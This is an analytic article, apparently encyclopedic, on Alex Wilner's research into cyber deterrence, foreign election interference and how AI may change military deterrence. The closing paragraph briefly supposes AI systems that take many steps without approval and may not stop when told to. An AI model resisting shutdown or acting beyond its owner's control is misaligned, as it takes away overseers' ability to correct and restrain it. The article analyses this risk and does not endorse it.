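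Wilner and a team of ten graduate students compiled data on cyber incidents in Canada and abroad. Carleton University quotes his conclusion that the vast majority come from criminals who steal data to sell it, rather than from governments or armies. Threats of military retaliation will not deter such criminals, though the threat of prosecution may deter those within reach of the police. Cities, companies and private citizens have no legal right to strike back, so Wilner suggests that the federal government deter attacks on their behalf. Strategists call this extended deterrence, and the usual example is the American promise to protect its allies.

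Martin Libicki, who wrote the other chapter that Marsh admired, thinks denial has dim prospects, although it looks like the natural remedy because strong defences work even against unidentified attackers. An attacker can find out whether a network is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it. He also does most of the expensive work beforehand, so when he is ready to strike, his confidence depends more on his own preparations than on the target's defences. Libicki's argument is strongest for a state that wants one particular target. A thief who only wants money can attack someone with weaker security instead, so denial may only shift the theft to another victim.

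Wilner told Mathieu (2021), who was writing for Carleton, that the range of actors and targets made cyber deterrence difficult, "but it is doable and worth expanding upon." *US Cyber Deterrence: Practice Guiding Theory* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2020), his main article on the subject, concludes that practice is guiding theory. During the Cold War, ideas had largely passed from scholars to governments. In his 2024 chapter, Wilner cites the article for the early development of norms against cyberattacks on critical civilian infrastructure and against economic espionage. Practice is a reasonable source of ideas, but a policy's adoption does not show that it has deterred anyone.

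A deterred attack leaves no trace in any domain. Counting attempts and successes helps less with cyberattacks than with bombings, because defenders do not notice every attempted cyberattack. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) use wargames, where researchers can watch players decide whether to attack. A game can show which threats players take seriously, but it is weaker evidence about real attackers, who have more to gain and lose.

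### Advice to Canada

In 2022 Wilner tried to turn this work into policy. The federal government had instructed four ministers to find ways to deter cyberattacks, and that year's budget gave the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, $875 million over five years to prevent and defend against them. Wilner (2022) replied in the *Ottawa Citizen* on May 18 that deterring cyberattacks was harder than deciding to do so, and that Canada needed intent, capability and communication.

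Intent meant a national policy on deterrence. Canada had never had one because it had always relied on its allies. Wilner thought allies could still help deter the worst attacks, such as widespread destruction of civilian infrastructure, but would not respond to lesser ones. Canada therefore had to say in broad terms what it would not tolerate. An attacker may read such red lines as permission for everything just short of them, a risk Wilner does not discuss in either 2022 piece.

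The capability Wilner described extended well beyond the armed forces. National Defence and CSE would be able to retaliate, the police and the Department of Justice would prosecute, and Global Affairs would impose sanctions and name the culprits. Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's computing, would help make federal networks harder to enter. One office, perhaps the Privy Council Office or Public Safety Canada, would speak for all of them.

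His model for communication was President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. This is an odd choice because the order mostly covers how American federal agencies should secure their own networks and the software they buy. An adversary could learn from it that attacks would become harder, but little about how the United States would respond to them.

### Foreign interference in elections

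Wilner applies all three forms of deterrence most fully to election interference. He and Marshall Palmer, who had researched the subject as a doctoral student at Carleton, published *Deterrence and Foreign Election Intervention* in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* in 2024. Wilner drew on the article in *Summary Report*, a submission to Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference, to describe what a Canadian strategy would look like.

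To punish interference, Wilner would have Canada invest openly in investigating and prosecuting the people and organizations that promote it domestically, so that others could see the risk. Canada and its allies would also threaten the sponsoring states with sanctions and exposure. He would reserve military or cyber retaliation for extreme cases, in which interference endangered critical infrastructure.

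Denial would aim to make interference ineffective. Governments would teach citizens to recognize disinformation and press online platforms to remove it. Better cybersecurity would make it harder to steal private material that a foreign power could use to influence an election or an elected official.

Delegitimization would make accepting foreign help shameful. Wilner's most persuasive example is a local Canadian politician who turns down such help because voters would consider it a disgrace. Such a politician is much easier to deter than a foreign intelligence service because he is publicly known, has a reputation to protect, depends on the voters whose disapproval is the threat, and is subject to Canadian courts.

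An article in *War on the Rocks* argues that deterring electoral interference is not feasible. Governments usually interfere covertly, and their targets rarely catch them during the campaign. If the interference works, the winner has no reason to punish the country that helped him. The article adds that no democracy is known to have deterred an intervention, but this is weak evidence because outsiders would not know if a foreign government had quietly dropped a plan. The argument about the winner's incentives is much stronger, and it applies to any punishment that elected leaders control. Independent prosecutors are a partial answer, since they can pursue a candidate's accomplices whoever wins.

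The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, notes that fear of a mistaken accusation often keeps governments from naming a culprit their intelligence services have identified. Wilner's strategy relies on exposure both to punish and to shame culprits, so this reluctance would weaken two of its three parts.

Some proposals for retaliation would also undermine the norm that delegitimization relies on. Another *War on the Rocks* article, which is sceptical of such efforts, cites the writer Thomas Wright's suggestion that the United States might respond to interference by intervening in the adversary's elections or politics, through factual information campaigns or similar measures. A country that did so would find it harder to call interference disgraceful. In an account of his doctoral research in Carleton University's *Grad Research*, Palmer rejected interference in other countries'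 elections. He recommended well-funded newspapers, swift prosecution of illegal political activity and less polarization. He reasoned that voters make interference easier when they care more about their party winning than about a fair election.

Wilner told the inquiry that deterring all interference was probably impossible, but that deterring some actors from some forms of it, some of the time, was entirely feasible. This claim is cautious enough that no single failure could disprove it. The domestic part is easier to test than most of his work on deterrence, because a politician who refuses a foreign offer can report it, and researchers could compare the number of reports before and after a change in the law.

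## The move to artificial intelligence

Wilner came to artificial intelligence (AI) through cybersecurity. He wrote about both in a 2018 article, *Cybersecurity and Its Discontents*, and began a research project on AI and deterrence that year. The Department of National Defence funded the project with grants for 2018/19, 2019/20 and 2020/21. A NATO conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence*, followed in 2019.

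He then hosted a two-day conference at Carleton for 60 people from universities, think tanks, government, the armed forces and industry. The university's announcement, *New Research Explores AI's Implications for Defence, National Security and Intelligence*, gives the dates as February 24 and 25, without a year. It was almost certainly 2020, because the National Defence program that paid for the event also funded his AI project in 2019/20. In an interview for the announcement, Wilner said he expected AI to make coercive threats more certain and more severe, but added, "We don't know yet".

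His fullest account of the subject is *New Technologies and Deterrence* (2021), a chapter he wrote with Casey Babb, then a doctoral student at NPSIA. They describe it as "structured speculation" about how AI might change military deterrence between states.

### Prediction and hyper-coercion

Wilner and Babb begin with intelligence, where software can sort far more data than analysts can and pick out small anomalies in an adversary's activity. Darrell West and John Allen use "hyperwar" for a conflict in which commanders receive this kind of analysis almost in real time. Wilner and Babb extend the idea to "hyper-coercion", which they define as "the ability to foresee and forestall an adversary's next move".

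A defender would compare an adversary's past behavior with its current behavior, forecast its next step and act first. If this happened often enough, the adversary might come to believe that the defender would anticipate any attempt, and stop trying. Only that decision to stop would count as deterrence under Wilner's test of choice.

Attacks are rare, which makes forecasts of them hard to act on. In an invented example, a rival plans an attack in 10 of 1,000 tense weeks. The defender's system detects 90% of the plans and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks, so it produces 9 correct warnings and about 50 false alarms. The rival still has a good reason to hold back, because planning an attack is much more likely to bring a response than staying quiet. But a defender who acted on every alarm would start five or six needless confrontations for each attack it stopped, and if it responded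 with military strikes, some of those confrontations could become wars.

The chapter's most striking evidence comes from policing in Jinan, China, where cameras with facial recognition match jaywalkers to their identity photos. The authorities can then show the offenders' details on roadside screens and fine them automatically. Jaywalking fell by 90%. This is good evidence that people behave better when they expect to be caught, but a jaywalker gives up very little by waiting for the light, and the city already has his photograph. The cameras also record what someone has already done, so we learn little from them about forecasting what a government will do next.

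Forecasting also needs usable data. *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (Salt, 2025) reports on a conference held by Triple Helix, the network Wilner co-directs. Defence firms at the conference described equipment that still relies on paper logs. Security classifications can also stop military staff from using sensitive data with commercial AI tools.

Wilner and Babb expect AI to lift the fog of war. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) agrees that better information would help, because misperception often causes deterrence to fail, but only if the algorithms are reliable and the data unbiased. She also cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". If he is right, adversaries who know they are being monitored with AI will feed it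 misleading data.

### Defences, swarms and speed

AI could strengthen denial by making missile defences faster and more accurate, or by keeping intruders out of computer networks so persistently that they stop trying. It could also strengthen punishment, where Wilner and Babb focus mostly on swarms. In a swarm, thousands of small, cheap drones coordinate to overwhelm a target, such as a destroyer, that could easily defeat any one of them.

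Swarms would push commanders to let machines choose targets, because nobody could approve targets one by one for a thousand drones attacking together. With most armed drones today, a person approves each target. Some ship defences select and fire on incoming missiles by themselves while a person watches and can intervene. Israel's Harpy drone has more autonomy. It circles an area for hours and chooses which enemy radar to destroy, so the person who launches it does not know in advance what it will hit.

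The chapter therefore describes AI as improving both denial and punishment, but offers no way to tell which effect will be larger. Wilner and Babb cite the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks AI's speed and precision should favour the attacker. *Deception and Detection* (2026), an article in *International Security*, argues that in cyberspace AI instead favours defence over offence. Both could be right, since drones attacking a warship have little in common with hackers attacking a network. If the article is right, it supports Wilner's hope for denial in cyberspace, but it does not answer Libicki's objection that hackers learn how strong a network is only by attacking it.

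Speed creates a different danger. When both sides rely on AI, each side's software reacts to the other's, and an insight may be out of date within moments, so a commander who sees an opening has reason to use it at once. The same pressure could affect nuclear weapons. At workshops in 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored what would happen if a state came to believe that a rival could find all of its nuclear launchers. The state might fire early to avoid losing them, or build many more, even if the rival could not really find them.

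Wilner and Babb also worry about a "flash war", in which two military systems might escalate against each other before anyone understood what was happening. The term is an analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because trading programs have standing permission to buy and sell, whereas a weapon can fire on its own only if a commander has allowed it to. A government could use AI for fast analysis and still leave the decision to fire with people. But it would then be slower than a rival that let its weapons fire without a human decision, which is the pressure Wilner and Babb describe.

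### The signalling dilemma

Wilner and Babb ask how a state can communicate a capability "when that capability is a computer program". They took up the problem again with Jessica Davis, a former Canadian intelligence analyst, in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (2021), which drew on dozens of interviews and consultations with experts in North America, Europe, Israel and elsewhere.

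A secret capability deters nobody, but once a government reveals it, adversaries can learn to evade it. Joe Burton, a security researcher in New Zealand, said nuclear deterrence had worked because everyone knew what a nuclear explosion looked like. AI has no equivalent. Richard Pinch, a former adviser at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, warned that disclosure would mean "educating the adversary".

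The invented numbers from the first section show when disclosure is worthwhile. Suppose a smuggler values a successful trip at 100 and has an expected punishment of 40. New AI surveillance cuts his real chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3.

| The surveillance is | Chance of success he expects | Cost of evading it | Value of the trip to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 0.6 | 0 | +20 |
| Known and impossible to evade | 0.3 | 0 | −10 |
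| Known and cheap to evade | 0.6 | 5 | +15 |
| Known and costly to evade | 0.6 | 30 | −10 |

If the surveillance is secret, he sets out and usually fails, so it defends the border but does not deter him. Disclosing it deters him if he cannot evade it or if evading it costs more than 20. If evasion costs less, disclosure does harm, because he goes ahead and his real chance of success returns to 0.6.

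Anthony Finkelstein, then the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security, proposed letting adversaries know that a system exists but not how it works. The proposal is sensible, though a government with no such system could make the same announcement. Publishing the system's results, such as the number of boats intercepted, would be more convincing and would still reveal little about how it works.

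Darek Saunders of the European Border and Coast Guard Agency pointed out that agencies do not disclose how they detect things, so an adversary cannot tell whether AI, good intelligence or bad luck exposed him. Wilner and colleagues conclude that it will be nearly impossible to credit AI with deterring anyone unless governments disclose more. This is a serious problem for researchers but less of one for border guards, because a smuggler who keeps losing boats will lower his estimate of his chances even without knowing the cause, and may quit.

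Some smugglers did work out or guess the cause. When the European Union used AI to intercept more of the boats taking people across the Mediterranean to Italy and Spain, smugglers sent out misleading phone data to confuse the systems tracking them. Wilner and colleagues say that such adaptation can be seen as a success, because it burdens the adversary, or as a failure, because it makes the adversary more sophisticated. Which interpretation is right depends on how heavy the burden is. False phone signals probably cost little compared with the profit from a boat, so this case looks more like the third row of the table than the fourth. Figures on crossings or smugglers' prices before and after would help settle this, but the article gives none.

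Deterrence can also push the problem into another domain, for example if an adversary who finds the sea route closed turns to cyber operations.

Dave Palmer, who had worked at GCHQ and MI5, doubted that AI would deter criminals on the spot at a border. He thought it would more likely identify suspicious patterns for other agencies to act on later. Wilner's team studied a European project, iBorderCtrl, that tested the on-the-spot approach in 2019 at crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. A computer-generated figure questioned travellers while software scanned their faces for tiny signs of stress, which it treated as possible evidence of lying. A system like this might deter people who believed it worked, even if it detected lies badly, at least until its failures became widely known. A trial that compared crossings with and without the figure could measure this effect.

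Wilner and his colleagues interviewed experts rather than smugglers or hackers whom AI might have deterred. The experts are well placed to describe what governments are willing to disclose, but they can only infer how adversaries weigh their chances.

### Cheap AI and fewer limits

Private companies lead the development of AI and sell it widely. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that the barriers to entry were low. Wilner and Babb conclude that small states and armed groups may find new ways to coerce stronger opponents. Ukraine's drone strikes on a much larger Russian army support part of this argument, though they are clearer evidence for the value of cheap drones than of AI.

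Using AI is much easier than building it. Lonergan notes that advanced systems need complex algorithms, large amounts of good data and a great deal of computing power. A weak state can buy a finished model, but to develop its own it needs chips, energy and data centres, all of which a stronger rival can threaten. The spread of AI could therefore help weak states in a skirmish but leave strong states with more leverage over the technology.

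Wilner and Babb also expect governments that accept fewer ethical limits to have an advantage. French President Emmanuel Macron said he was "dead against" letting machines kill without human intervention. Wilner and Babb think China, Russia and Israel may be more willing to let machines make that decision. A state could announce that its weapons will choose their own targets, hoping to frighten an opponent that has promised never to allow this.

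Such an announcement might make a threat more believable because nobody could lose their nerve and call it off at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons and argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Lonergan points out that such threats also weaken reassurance. If nobody can recall the machine, or if the adversary merely suspects this, the adversary has less reason to believe that holding back will keep it safe.

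Using machines in place of soldiers is different from letting them make the decision. Wilner and Babb argue that machines make threats more credible because leaders no longer have to send people on suicide missions. In a footnote, they report Erik Gartzke's contrary view that a state risking only machines has less to lose and so finds it harder to show resolve. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on whether the adversary doubts the defender's ability to act or its willingness to accept losses.

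The 2021 interviews suggest that democracies vary in how cautious they are about using new technology for security, which complicates any simple contrast with unscrupulous autocracies. Germany is wary of government surveillance because of its history of authoritarian rule, while an Israeli interviewee reported "little resistance" to using new technology for national security. Differences like these could divide allies. Some might refuse to share training data or to act on intelligence from another country's AI, and forces without AI could slow down a coalition.

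Wilner returned to these themes in a 2022 essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to the series editors' introduction, reproduced in The Living Library's *The Ethics of Automated Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that countries willing to remove people from decisions could gain an advantage, and that diverging standards would make global rules harder to agree on. Three years later, Salt reported a similar concern that differences between Canadian, American and European regulation could keep allied systems from working together.

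### Deepfakes and recent work

Wilner is now studying deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, as tools of statecraft and coercion. In the 2021 chapter, he and Babb imagined Russia secretly threatening an American candidate with a fabricated video that could turn voters against him. They called this a new form of deterrence by delegitimization.

Blackmail seems a better name for it, because the threat is to punish the candidate by ruining his reputation, not to undermine his reasons for acting. The candidate would gain little by giving in, because a blackmailer who can fabricate one video can fabricate another, whereas a thief with a genuine recording can hand it over. The threat may also weaken as voters learn to doubt what they see, though that would make genuine recordings easier to deny too.

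His other recent work is more practical. His Carleton University profile lists a 2025 CIGI paper with Ryan Atkinson, *Artificial Intelligence and National Defence: A Strategic Foresight Analysis*, and a 2025 article with Corinne Ibalanky on using AI in Canada's financial intelligence system. National Defence gave him another grant for AI and deterrence in 2025. In February 2026 he moderated a session on speeding up the use of AI across Canadian defence, according to the program of the *AI in Defence Conference* (2026).

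### Outside assessments and general AI

Lonergan's essay is the most useful check on Wilner's work because it covers the same subject and reaches a more cautious conclusion. She argues that AI will have no uniform effect on deterrence, since "military AI" includes everything from logistics software to drones. Autonomy and speed can each make a threat more credible but a promise of restraint less credible. Wilner and Babb list similar benefits and dangers, but the term "hyper-coercion" suggests a single new capability, which their own evidence does not support.

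She also distinguishes between using AI to deter rivals and deterring rivals from developing or using AI. Wilner has given the second subject less attention. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers threaten to disable one another's projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lonergan thinks particular military uses of AI would be easier to deter than its development, because a defender trying to deter development would struggle to define what it was forbidding or to know when a rival had done it.

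Some scholars doubt that deterrence theory still applies. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* makes that argument about nuclear deterrence, but Wilner and Babb think the theory is flexible enough to adapt. The prerequisites from the first section still help to locate the problems, as the signalling dilemma shows, but the assumption that each side can estimate the other's strength may no longer hold. *Waltzing into Uncertainty* (2026) recalls Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons deter because they allow "easy calculations of what one country can do to another", whereas software makes such calculations difficult.

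The NATO paper set general AI aside as science fiction, which was a common view in 2019 but is a poor basis for planning in late 2026. General-purpose models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and work together in large teams. Most of Wilner's mechanisms do not depend on AI staying narrow, and the arguments about speed and cheap access look stronger now. The signalling dilemma has eased a little, since a rival can now buy access to many leading models and test them. The rival still can't see unreleased models or what an army has connected its models to.

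Wilner studies how states use AI, not whether AI systems share human goals. He and Babb discuss glitches and unintended chain reactions, and in his Carleton interview he raised human control as a question about the ethics of weapons. Otherwise, they largely treat AI as a tool that does what its owner wants. That assumption matters more when software can take many steps toward a goal without approval. A government that is unsure whether its own systems will stop when told to cannot credibly promise not to harm an adversary that shows restraint.
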